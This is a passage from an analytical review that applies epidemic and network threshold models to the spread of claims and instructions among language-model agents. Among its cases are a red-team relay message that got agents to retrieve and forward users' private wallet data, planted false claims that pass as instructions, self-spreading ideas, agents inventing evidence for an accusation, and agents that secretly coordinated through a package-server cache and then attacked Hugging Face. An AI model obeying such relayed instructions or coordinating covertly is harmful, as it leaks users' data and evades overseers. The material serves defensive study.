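Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower*, obtained a herd immunity level of 43 per cent at the same $R$ from a model with several age groups and three levels of social activity. The most active people tend to catch the disease first, and their immunity prevents more transmission than the average person's. Suppose half of a population has three times as many contacts as the other half, and people meet at random in proportion to their contacts. At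 $R = 2.5$, new infections begin to decline once 64 per cent of the active half and 29 per cent of the other half have been infected, which is 46 per cent of the whole population.

An epidemic does not stop at the herd immunity level, because people already infected continue to infect others. Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Superspreading Effect on Herd Immunity*, emphasise that the final share infected differs from this level. In the example with two halves, an uncontrolled epidemic would eventually infect 74 per cent of the population.

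The lower estimates also rely on a mean-field treatment of contacts. *Strength and weakness of disease-induced herd immunity in networks* (2023) emphasises that herd immunity works differently in network models. One reason is that a disease spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so immune people end up next to each other and part of their protection is redundant. Other parts of the network may have little immunity.

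Manaus, a Brazilian city of about two million people, seemed to offer a natural test of both herd immunity formulas. *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon during a largely unmitigated epidemic* (Buss, Prete and colleagues, 2021) used samples from blood donors and found antibodies in 44 per cent of the population in June 2020. After correcting for people whose antibodies had faded or never reached detectable levels, it estimated that 76 per cent had been infected by October. Both formulas would then predict no further large epidemic. Yet hospitals admitted 3,431 COVID-19 patients in the first 19 days of January 2021, up from 552 in the same days of December (Sabino, Buss and colleagues, 2021, *Resurgence of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, despite high seroprevalence*).

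Sabino and colleagues listed four possible explanations, which could all be partly true: the 76 per cent estimate was too high, immunity had faded, a new variant evaded immunity, or a new variant spread more easily. The first is plausible because blood donors are not a random sample and the corrections for fading antibodies were large. A household survey using finger-prick tests had found antibodies in fewer than a fifth of the residents tested, although the tests may have missed many past infections.

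The new variant could explain the second wave even if the estimate was right. In *Genomics and epidemiology of the P.1 SARS-CoV-2 lineage in Manaus, Brazil*, Faria, Mellan and colleagues (2021) estimated that the variant was 1.7 to 2.4 times as transmissible as earlier ones, and that past infection gave 54 to 79 per cent as much protection against it as against them. Suppose that $R$ was originally 2.5, that 76 per cent of people had been infected, and that they were fully protected against the old virus. Each case of the old virus would then infect 0.6 others. Each case of the new variant would infect 1.7, even with the lowest estimate of transmissibility and the highest estimate of protection.

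Manaus doesn't show whether the well-mixed formula or the uneven one was better, because the parameters changed during the test and researchers dispute how many people were immune when it began. An operator who corrects agents after an outbreak faces a similar problem, since the agents may still accept a reworded version of the same false claim.

### Hubs on the Internet

Percolation models led to the well-known claim that losing a few hubs would break up the Internet. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, removed nodes from a map of the Internet made up of 6,209 linked networks. Removing 2.5 per cent of nodes at random left the average distance between the others almost unchanged. Removing the best-connected 2.5 per cent more than tripled that distance, and removing the best-connected 3 per cent or so broke the map into disconnected pieces.

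Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, objected that the hubs in the physical network of routers are at the edge, not in the middle. A router has limited total capacity, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Engineers therefore put routers with many connections at the edge, to serve homes and offices, and build the core from routers with fewer, faster links. If a hub fails, its own customers lose service but the rest of the network keeps working.

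Doyle and colleagues compared an engineered network with a randomly grown one that matched it exactly in the number of links at each router. The random network had its hubs at the centre, depended on them, and could carry far less traffic. The number of links at each router was therefore not enough to distinguish the robust network from the fragile one.

The error here was in the topology, where hubs were assumed to connect the rest of the network to each other. The two studies also mapped different things. Albert and colleagues' nodes were whole networks run by separate organisations, so Doyle and colleagues' argument doesn't refute their calculation, but it does undermine the conclusion that an attacker could bring down the Internet by destroying its best-connected routers. Among AI agents, a coordinator that links 600 otherwise separate agents connects them to each other in a way that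 a help-desk agent answering 600 users does not.

### Electricity grids

On an electricity grid, even a perfect map of the links may be misleading, because when a line fails, its power shifts to other lines and may overload one far away. Suppose three parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts. If each carries 60 and one fails, the other two carry 90 each and survive. If each carries 70, the other two have to carry 105 each and also fail. The map is the same in both cases, so a percolation model would predict that the ends stay connected in both.

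In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated random failures and deliberate attacks on 40 areas of the eastern US grid and on a standard test network. In each case, they compared two measures based only on the network's map (average path length and loss of connections to generators) with the size of the blackout in a model of power flow and cascading failure.

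By all three measures, deliberate attacks did more damage than random failures, but the worst kind of attack differed from one measure to another. In individual simulations, the map-based measures correlated only mildly with blackout size, and Hines and colleagues concluded that such measures can be misleading when used alone. The main error was in how failures were assumed to spread. Agent systems that reassign a failed agent's tasks to the others could fail in the same way as the power grid, because overload can spread between agents that never exchange a message.

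### How common power laws are

Many predictions about hubs, including the vanishing threshold, assume that the number of links per node follows a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested this assumption on nearly 1,000 social, biological, technological and other networks. Only 4 per cent met their strictest criteria. A log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail but eventually falls off faster, fitted most of the networks as well as a power law or better.

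Critics replied that the test was too strict. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (*Scale-free networks well done*, 2019) argued that real data never follow a pure power law. They used a broader definition of scale-free that concerns only the far end of the tail, and found that such networks are not rare. Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, 2021) argued that a finite network cuts off the tail, which can make a true power law fail a standard test. After allowing for this, they found many more networks consistent with a power law.

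Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a power law, and it matters most for claims about networks that grow without limit. The degree-based threshold of a finite network depends on its mean squared degree, which can be large under either a power law or a log-normal distribution. An operator can calculate the mean squared degree from the agents' actual links without deciding which distribution fits best. The choice matters if the operator wants to predict the threshold after the system has grown tenfold, because two distributions that fit today's agents equally well can imply hubs of very different sizes in the larger system.

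## Experiments with language-model agents on controlled networks

In simulations on measured networks, researchers choose the transmission rule. Experiments with language models can test the rule, because the models generate the responses to what other agents write. Running many live models is expensive, so researchers either observe a handful of live agents or record how a model responds to every possible situation in a very simple task and use those responses to simulate thousands of agents.

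### Committed agents in populations of 10,000

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, by Passaro, Flint and colleagues, takes the second approach. Its agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents each choose one of two words, gaining points if they match and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembers its last five games, which makes 1,365 possible memories. The researchers knew how likely each language model was to choose either word for each memory. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) and eleven word pairs, and simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

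The agents played on four kinds of network. In one, every agent could meet every other (the well-mixed case). In another, every agent had four random links. The other two were random networks with power-law degrees, one with few hubs ($\gamma = 5$, 4.8 links on average) and one with large hubs ($\gamma = 2.5$, 8.6 links on average and up to 100).

To measure critical mass, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in agreement on one word and replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other. The critical mass is the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in half of the runs. The medians depended strongly on where the committed agents sat:

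| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

A well-mixed model can't account for the effect of position, because all its agents have the same one. Counting agents' links instead of the agents themselves explains nearly all of the difference. Each game takes place on a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 links plays far more often than an agent with four. On the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.6 per cent of agents hold about 16 per cent of all link ends. A random 16 per cent of agents also hold 16 per cent, and the least-connected 34.9 per cent hold about 17 per cent. On the other network, all three figures are about 13 per cent. Passaro and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it suggests that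 a typical convention falls once committed agents hold a certain share of the link ends, wherever they are in the network.

Hubs therefore have an advantage only to the extent that they have more conversations than other agents. If every agent had the same number of conversations, as with a fixed message budget, committed hubs should lose most of that advantage.

Some cases were far from the medians. For QwQ and the words "young" and "old", overturning one convention took 97.7 per cent of the agents, even when they occupied the hubs, while overturning the opposite convention took less than 0.1 per cent.

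### How far off the well-mixed estimate is

The next table gives the median critical mass for randomly placed agents. The preferred word is the one a well-mixed population usually settles on when it starts without a convention.

| Model | Convention to overturn | Four links each | Large hubs | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred word | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | Other word | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
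| Phi-4 | Preferred word | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other word | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred word | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Other word | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred word | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other word | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for one direction with QwQ, sparse networks were easier to tip than well-mixed populations. The well-mixed estimate was up to 3.3 times too high, so relying on it would lead an operator to overestimate the system's resistance. When the agents ran on Llama and started from the preferred word, the sparse network was the hardest to tip. QwQ showed no consistent trend for its preferred word. In the last row, the network made no significant difference, because for most word pairs between one and 32 agents out of 10,000 were enough to tip any of the networks. An operator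 therefore can't correct a well-mixed estimate by a standard factor without knowing which model the agents run.

The well-mixed model was better at predicting which word wins when agents start with no convention. In 40 of 42 combinations of language model and word pair, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Well-mixed populations of 10,000 always chose "she" over "he", but when each agent had four links, "he" won 95 per cent of the runs. The reversal became more complete as the population grew, so chance in small populations cannot explain it.

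Predictions of speed were more accurate when agents had more links. With four links each, QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as a well-mixed population, depending on the word pair. With 16 links, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. Gleeson and colleagues found a similar pattern for the SIS model, where simple theory worked better when nodes had well-connected neighbours.

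### The effect of keeping the same neighbours

In a fixed network, unlike a well-mixed population, agents may have different numbers of links and they keep meeting the same neighbours. To separate these two effects, Passaro and colleagues ran a control in which they redrew all the links before every game but kept each agent's number of links the same. This preserves the hubs but prevents neighbours from building up a shared history. Any difference between the fixed and reshuffled networks must come from the correlations between neighbours that mean-field theory leaves out.

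The clearest result came from Llama agents choosing between the words "young" and "old". Well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more agents never agreed on a word. When each agent had four fixed links, every run reached agreement, even with 100,000 agents, but no run did when the four links were reshuffled. Mean-field theory predicts permanent disagreement here, which is wrong for the fixed network at every size tested.

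In most other cases, fixed neighbours delayed agreement. Reshuffling neighbours shortened the typical time to consensus by 14 per cent, and by 45 per cent in the ten slowest cases. Passaro and colleagues suggest that groups of neighbours settle on their own word and keep using it when the rest of the population does not.

They did not repeat the control for critical mass. But when every agent has four links, reshuffling before each game amounts to pairing agents at random, which is the well-mixed case, so the gap between the "four links each" and "well-mixed" columns above already measures the effect of fixed neighbours. Fixed neighbours made most conventions easier to overturn, probably because some agents have two or three committed neighbours and hear the new word in most of their games. It is unclear why fixed neighbours made Llama's preferred words harder to overturn.

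### Population size

The recorded responses come from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), which used them to study well-mixed populations of different sizes. In a small population, a chance run of early matches often decides which word wins. In a large one, agents' responses to the games they remember steer the population towards one word, which may not be the word a single agent would choose at the start. For one word pair with GPT-4o, the favoured word won 63 per cent of runs in the smallest of four populations and all runs in the largest.

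The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Mean-field equations correctly predicted the result above that size, including the cases in which well-mixed agents never agree, but could not predict the outcome of individual runs in smaller groups.

Mean-field theory requires large populations, but most experiments with live agents involve fewer than ten. An operator who tests a team of 20 agents and then deploys 2,000 may find that the larger group settles on a different convention. In one case, a single Llama agent preferred one of two words, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

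*Indirect tipping* found that critical mass changes with population size too. In small populations it varied from run to run. As the population grew, it rose for some pairs of conventions and fell for others before levelling off. A test on a small population therefore doesn't show whether the critical mass in a larger one will be higher or lower. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how agents respond to the majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. As group size increased, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken. The paper concludes that larger groups are at least as easy to mislead as smaller ones.

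### A separate critical mass for each alternative

Critical mass also depends on what the committed agents promote. *Indirect tipping* measured it for every pairing of eight words in well-mixed populations. With a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent.

A convention that resists a direct challenge may still be replaced in two steps, through a third convention that is easier to establish and easier to displace. However, fewer than 10 per cent of the two-step routes took a smaller total number of committed agents than the direct change. Making a third word available, even when no agent promoted it, lowered the critical mass for many changes, especially the hardest ones, and raised it for others.

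An operator who measures a critical mass of 40 per cent for one alternative therefore learns little about the critical mass for others. With eight words, there are 56 possible changes from one word to another, and agents that write free text can invent alternatives nobody tested. All the agents in these populations ran the same model, and no word was more useful than another, but neither condition is likely to hold in a working system.

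### Transmission rates fitted to five agents

Live agents can exchange full messages, but the groups are small and the networks are mostly stars, chains or complete graphs. Xie and colleagues fitted a mean-field model to five such agents. If $s_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ holds the contagion in a given round, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)s_i(t) + \left(1-s_i(t)\right)\left[1-\prod_j\left(1-\beta s_j(t)\right)\right],$$

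where $j$ runs over the agents whose messages $i$ reads. An agent drops the contagion with probability $\delta$ per round, and each infected source passes it on with probability $\beta$. Near zero infection the equation gives a spectral threshold, with growth predicted if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$.

The contagion in this test was a random codeword. An agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword, so $\beta$ measures how readily agents repeat a string, not how readily they believe a claim. Each network had 20 trials of five rounds. Xie and colleagues report the fitted values and the final coverage, the share of agents infected at the end. The last two columns are calculated from each network's links.

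| Network | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Final coverage | $\rho(A)$ | $R = \beta\rho(A)/\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% | 2 | Infinite |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with random return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% | 0, or 1 to 1.7 | 0, or 43 to 74 |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 | 59 |

$\beta$ is two and a half times as high in the chain as in the mesh, so it does not describe the agents alone. An operator who measured it in the chain would expect one infected agent in the mesh to infect 3.7 of the other four in the next round, whereas the value measured in the mesh gives 1.5.

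An agent that reads four messages may pay less attention to each. The fitting method could also be responsible. It starts every agent at the average coverage observed in the first round, regardless of where the codeword entered, and then adjusts two parameters to match only four later points. With so few points, the close fit is weak evidence for the model.

Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to false claims planted in six existing agent frameworks. The fitted values differed even between frameworks with the same topology, at 0.99 and 0.59 for two chains and 0.47 and 0.22 for two stars. Wording had a larger effect. A false claim stated plainly almost never reached the final output, but in five of the six frameworks the same kind of claim reached it in at least 76 per cent of runs when presented as a legitimate instruction. The transmission rate therefore depends on the message and the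 software as well as the network.

### Why the threshold fails for a chain

The one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so the criterion $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$ becomes $0 > 0.005$, which is false, and predicts no growth. But the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents. Xie and colleagues don't give $\rho(A)$ for the chain or discuss the conflict, and the table in which they apply the criterion covers only a star and a mesh. They do call the criterion a heuristic, not a deployment guarantee.

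The eigenvalues are zero because the network has no loops. If $A$ is the adjacency matrix, the entries of $A^n$ count the $n$-step routes between agents. In a one-way chain of five agents, no route is longer than four steps, so $A^5$ contains only zeros and every eigenvalue of $A$ must be zero. The same is true of any network in which messages never return to an agent that has already handled them.

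A spectral threshold describes long-run growth, and a contagion can't sustain itself without loops. The threshold correctly predicts that the codeword would eventually disappear. But at $\delta = 0.005$ an agent keeps the codeword for 200 rounds on average, while the chain finishes in five rounds. If only the first agent is infected at the start, the fitted equation gives 93 per cent coverage after four rounds. The equation predicts the spread along the chain well, and the error comes only from reducing it to a threshold.

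This matters because many agent systems are pipelines, in which a planner writes to a coder and the coder to a reviewer. They can also branch. If one agent writes to ten others, and each of those writes to ten more, the system has 111 agents and a spectral radius of zero. A false claim that crosses each link half of the time would still reach 31 agents on average. For a pipeline, an operator should add up the chances of transmission along every route downstream of an agent. In the five-agent chain, with one attempt per link, that gives

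$$1 + \beta + \beta^2 + \beta^3 + \beta^4 \approx 4.3$$

agents, including the first. If several routes lead to the same agent, the sum overstates the spread, which is the safer error.

A single return link would raise $R$ from 0 to above 40, although the chain with return links had slightly lower final coverage than the chain without them. The criterion can also overpredict spread. When Xie and colleagues added a filter that checks claims before passing them on, the fitted $\beta$ in a four-agent star and a four-agent mesh fell to between 0.04 and 0.07. The fitted $\delta$ was zero, so any positive $\beta$ was above the threshold, but final coverage was between 4 and 18 per cent, less than one agent on average.

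The spectral radius also does not depend on where a contagion starts. In two frameworks whose agents were arranged in a star, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other.

### Contagions that weaken or change as they spread

A reproduction number describes repeated generations of infection, so using one means assuming that the tenth agent to receive a claim is as infectious as the first. Suppose instead that the first agent infects two others, each of those infects one, and the average number infected per agent keeps halving with each generation. The contagion starts with $R = 2$ but stops after reaching about six agents.

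Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* with ideas that lead agents to pass them on. They used an automated search to find versions that spread well, and tried them first on teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. The ideas often spread when the first infected agent could write to everyone. When it could write to only one agent, which could then write to the rest, adoption was low because the ideas usually failed to spread beyond that second agent.

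In a second test, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, keeping only what they had written to files. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed some ideas through ten of these meetings, or hops. Infection rates dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant, but the content often drifted. For example, an argument for AI rights turned into a general promise to take other minds seriously. The search had selected these ideas because they survived two hops, so their steady infection rates may not be typical.

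$R$ is hard to interpret when a message changes as it spreads. An operator who counts all of the message's descendants may include harmless ones, but searching only for the original wording may miss versions that still do damage.

Papadopoulos and colleagues note that if each contact succeeds with probability $p$, an idea spreads when infected agents each meet more than about $1/p$ others. This is the condition $R > 1$, where $R$ is $p$ times the number of contacts. But $p$ varied even among agents running the same model. Agents that saved the idea in their standing instructions passed it on in 55 per cent of meetings, compared with 17 per cent for agents that saved it in another file. Agents in the first group would each need about two contacts for the idea to spread, and those in the second about six.

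Differences between models were larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. Agents with work to do also spread the ideas less, mostly because they focused on their tasks and didn't pass the ideas on. Since most agents in the paired test had no other work, its infection rates are probably higher than those in a working system.

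The results did not carry over to a simulated social network either, where the same search found no message that spread by persuasion alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and those that adopted an idea reposted it in a much weaker form.

*Thought Virus*, presented at ICML 2026, found a different kind of weakening, in which a bias grew weaker but did not vanish as it passed through a network of six agents. The researchers biased one agent towards a concept by adding unrelated text to its prompt, and the bias spread this way on both topologies they tried. An agent with a slight bias is neither infected nor susceptible, so the result is hard to express as a reproduction number.

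### Influence without a threshold

Models of opinion treat belief as a matter of degree, and some of them have no spreading threshold. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, applied one such model, from sociology, to language-model agents. In its simplest form, an agent's belief in each round is a weighted average of its initial belief $s_i$ and the current beliefs of its neighbours,

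$$b_i(t+1) = g\,s_i + (1-g)\sum_j w_{ij}b_j(t),$$

where $g$ is the agent's stubbornness and $w_{ij}$ is the trust it places in agent $j$. Abedini and colleagues report that the full model, which also lets agents give extra weight to their current belief, closely matched discussions among several families of language models on stars and fully connected networks.

Suppose one agent in a fully connected group insists on a false claim and never changes its mind, while the others start out certain that the claim is false. If each of them places trust $w$ in the insistent agent, their belief in the claim settles at

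$$b = \frac{(1-g)w}{1-(1-g)(1-w)}.$$

If the others have no stubbornness, $b$ is 1 however large the group is, so a single agent eventually convinces everyone. With a stubbornness of $g = 0.1$ and equal trust in all the other agents, belief settles at 64 per cent in a group of six and at 8 per cent in a group of 100. Belief falls smoothly as stubbornness or group size rises, with no threshold below which the influence dies out.

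Abedini and colleagues find that larger groups, more stubborn agents and less trust in possible attackers all make a system safer, although very stubborn agents have trouble reaching agreement. An operator of agents that behave like this would have to decide how large a shift in belief is acceptable, because the shift falls to zero only if the other agents ignore the insistent one.

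## What deployed agent networks look like

Researchers decide which agents can contact each other in a laboratory network, but in a deployed one the contacts depend on the software, the tasks and sometimes the agents themselves. The best-documented case is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum launched in January 2026 and meant for AI agents only. Agents post in communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote. Several groups have mapped who responds to whom on Moltbook, and their maps differ enough that the same contagion can be above the spreading threshold on one map and below it on another.

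### Who replies to whom on Moltbook

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, covered the first three and a half days. On this map an agent has a link to every agent whose post or comment it replied to, which gives 70,145 links among 5,981 agents. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, covered twelve days but counted only comments made directly on posts, and found 109,032 links among 14,067 agents. Nearly every figure they report conflicts with the well-mixed model:

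| Measurement | Value | What the well-mixed model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents that each agent replied to (Holtz) | Mean 11.7, median 1 | Everyone has the same number of links |
| Clustering (Holtz) | 0.470 local, 0.043 global | Neighbours are linked no more often than other pairs (about 0.004 here) |
| Correlation between the degrees of linked agents (Holtz) | −0.210 | Contacts are random, so about zero |
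| Share of links that run both ways | 0.197 (Holtz), 0.010 (Price and colleagues) | Contacts run equally in both directions |
| Time between an account's first and last action (Price and colleagues) | Median 2.48 minutes | The same agents stay linked throughout |

The two clustering figures differ because the local one gives every agent equal weight. An agent that replied to only two others, who also replied to each other, has a local clustering of 1. The global figure gives equal weight to every pair of neighbours, so hubs count for far more, since a hub with 1,000 neighbours has 499,500 pairs. A contagion that travels through hubs will therefore waste fewer transmissions on agents it has already reached than the local figure of 0.470 implies.

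The gap in reciprocity probably comes mostly from what each study counted. If agent A comments on B's post and B answers underneath, Holtz records a link in each direction, whereas Price and colleagues record only A's comment. Even in Holtz's network, conversations are short, and 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply.

The median lifespan also needs careful reading because 46 per cent of accounts acted only once, which gives them a lifespan of zero, while 24 per cent were active for at least a day. Most agents therefore had little time to pass anything on by posting, and many pairs of agents on the map were never active at the same time. The number of others an agent comments on also depends on the length of the observation, as the theory of temporal networks predicts. On the daily networks that Price and colleagues report, an agent commented on roughly two to six others on average,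 compared with 7.8 over all twelve days.

Correcting the well-mixed estimate would take more than knowing every agent's degree. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) mapped a network of 17,417 agents and compared it with randomly rewired networks in which every agent kept its number of incoming and outgoing links. The real network had more clustering and a more negative degree correlation. Clustering tends to raise the spreading threshold, but a negative degree correlation can make the degree-based estimate either too high or too low.

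### One account with more influence than the average suggests

With one-way links, the well-mixed formula fails only if in-degree and out-degree are correlated. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) mapped 22,021 agents with 209,504 links, an average of 9.5 incoming and 9.5 outgoing links per agent. They found a correlation of 0.211 between the two.

They also list the degrees of the ten agents that rank highest on PageRank, a measure of influence. This is enough for a rough calculation. The degree-based formula for directed networks replaces the mean degree with

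$$\frac{\sum_i k_i^{\text{in}}k_i^{\text{out}}}{L},$$

where $L$ is the number of links. The top-ranked account, eudaemon_0, has an in-degree of 1,244 and an out-degree of 2,368. It contributes 14.1 to this quantity by itself, more than the well-mixed value of 9.5 for the whole network. The ten accounts together contribute 18.3. At $\beta/\mu = 0.08$, the well-mixed $R$ is 0.76 and the degree-based $R$ is at least 1.46.

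Most of the excess comes from one account, eudaemon_0, so a claim that never reaches it may still die out quickly. An operator would learn more from watching that account than from measuring the average.

The direction of links also limits where a contagion can persist. In the comment network of Price and colleagues, only 18 per cent of agents, about 2,560, belong to the largest group in which every agent can reach every other by following links in their direction. Nearly all the others belong to no loop. If a contagion crossed links in one direction only, it could sustain itself only within that largest group. If agents also read the comments on their own posts, each link works both ways and this limit disappears.

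### How the definition of a link changes the threshold

Price and colleagues drew a second map from the same data, in which two agents are linked if they posted in the same community. It has 10,191 agents and 31,995,740 links. Each link has two ends, so the mean degree is

$$\frac{2 \times 31{,}995{,}740}{10{,}191} \approx 6{,}279.$$

The well-mixed threshold is one over the mean degree, so it depends heavily on the choice of map:

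| Two agents are linked if | Agents | Mean links per agent | Well-mixed threshold for $\beta/\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They posted in the same community | 10,191 | 6,279 | 0.00016 |
| They posted in the same community, leaving out those with over 100 members | 804 | 8.4 | 0.12 |
| One commented on the other's post | 14,067 | 15.4 | 0.065 |
| One replied to the other, counted in one direction (Holtz) | 5,981 | 11.7 | 0.085 |
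| One replied to the other, direction ignored (Holtz) | 5,981 | 21.1 | 0.047 |

The first threshold is over 500 times lower than the one for Holtz's 11.7 links, but that comparison mixes two crawls and compares undirected links with links counted in one direction. In the data of Price and colleagues, the thresholds for the two maps still differ by a factor of about 400 when direction is ignored on both. If an operator measures $\beta/\mu = 0.01$ for a false claim, $R$ is 0.15 on the comment map and 63 on the community map.

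The operator can avoid this error by measuring transmission on the same kind of link that the map records. If an agent with a false claim infects 1.5 others on average, that is about 0.1 infections per comment link or 0.00024 per community link, and $R$ is 1.5 on either map. The factor of 400 appears when someone multiplies the transmission rate for one kind of link by the number of links of another kind. An operator could easily do this by accident, for example by testing how often an agent believes a direct message and then multiplying by the number of agents in its workspace.

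Most of the 32 million links come from a single community called general. When Price and colleagues left out all communities with more than 100 members, the mean degree fell from 6,279 to 8.4 and the network split into 99 groups.

The definition of a link affects the other assumptions too. The community map contains 62 per cent of all possible links, so it is close to a well-mixed population. Its global clustering is 0.991, but only because the definition links everyone in a community to everyone else. Its degree correlation is +0.81, which means that hubs tend to link to other hubs, whereas the comment map's correlation of −0.09 suggests a slight tendency for hubs to link to agents with few links.

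### What the Moltbook maps leave out

The right definition depends on what agents read, and none of these data sets records that. A comment is good evidence that the commenter read the post, so a claim could have travelled from the author to the commenter, against the direction of the link. The data don't show whether the author read the comment. An agent can also read a malicious instruction and act on it without commenting. Moltbook publishes the number of votes on a post but not who cast them. One post had 886,840 upvotes, while no agent on the comment map received comments from more than 423 others. If those votes are genuine, the comment map misses most of the exposure to popular posts.

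The data include no silent agents. Price and colleagues observed 15,083 active accounts, about 1 per cent of the 1.5 million sign-ups that Moltbook had reported by 2 February. Many of those sign-ups may never have read anything, but the data don't distinguish them from silent agents that read every day.

The missing links are also mainly around the most popular authors, because Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post. Li and colleagues' data include a post with 20,209 comments, and the same limit would keep about one in 200 of them. Since hubs have a large effect on the threshold, losing their links makes the network look safer than it is. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,050 posts instead of the planned 10,000 because the site limits automated requests. It reports a mean degree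 of 4.2 and a clustering of 0.109, well below the local clustering in the larger crawls. The difference could reflect the smaller sample or changes on Moltbook since the earlier crawls.

Some Moltbook accounts may not be AI agents. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the platform had little or no means of checking who operated an account, and Hou and Ji treat it as a mixture of humans and AI. A script that posts the same line every hour can spread a claim but can't adopt one from another account. Holtz found that 34 per cent of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates made up 16 per cent of all messages. Counting each copy as a new infection might therefore give a high $R$ for text that a few operators had programmed their accounts to post.

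None of these five studies estimates a transmission rate or a reproduction number. To estimate either, researchers would have to know which of the agents that read a claim repeated it and which did not. They would also have to rule out common causes, because two agents that run the same model with similar instructions may make the same claim even if neither read the other's output.

### A message that kept circulating on a company platform

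Much less is known about agents inside companies. The most detailed account is Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), which describes attacks the researchers staged on a live internal platform. The platform had more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, which used a forum, direct messages and a marketplace. They ran on several OpenAI models, and a timer activated each one every few minutes.

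In one test, the researchers sent a single agent a message that described a relay game. The agent was to retrieve private data about its user's wallet, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents in the test group complied. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for over twelve minutes, using more than 100 model calls, until the agents reached a limit on how many actions they could take.

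Each agent forwarded the message to one other, so $R$ was about 1. In the standard models, a contagion with $R = 1$ usually dies out quickly. If the number of new infections per agent followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, a chain would survive six generations 24 per cent of the time. The relay instructions removed most of that randomness by telling each agent to choose exactly one recipient.

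Once the sixth agent was infected, the group had no agents left to infect, so an SIR contagion would have stopped. This one continued because agents that had already complied did so again, as in the SIS model. The agents did not recover by recognising the attack, and the contagion stopped only because of the action limit.

The attacker also controlled $R$ through the wording of the message. A message that asked to be sent to two recipients could have had an $R$ of up to 2 on the same platform with the same agents. The directory let an agent contact anyone, so a map of permitted contacts would have shown around 100 links per agent, but each agent used only one at a time. Neither the mean number of links nor the spectral radius of that map would have predicted how the message spread.

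The spread in a second test is hard to describe with any constant transmission rate. The researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, with 108 of the comments coming from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented supporting evidence, and Microsoft Research reports that as the discussion grew, more agents treated the accusation as credible. This resembles complex contagion, but the researchers didn't compare the post with one that had no early support, so the test doesn't show how much that support mattered.

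Susceptibility also changed over time. One agent wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. A transmission rate measured in the first week would have been too high for those agents later. In another case, an agent reworded the attacker's request before passing it on, so a search for the original text would have missed the attack after one step. Microsoft Research recommends that operators record what each agent tells which others. Its account does not map the platform's traffic.

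### Agents that were meant to have no links

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, reconstructs how the agents communicated. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, so the intended network had no links along which a contagion could spread.

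But the agents all installed software from the same package server, and some noticed traces of other agents' activity there. One of them set up a message board in the server's cache. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

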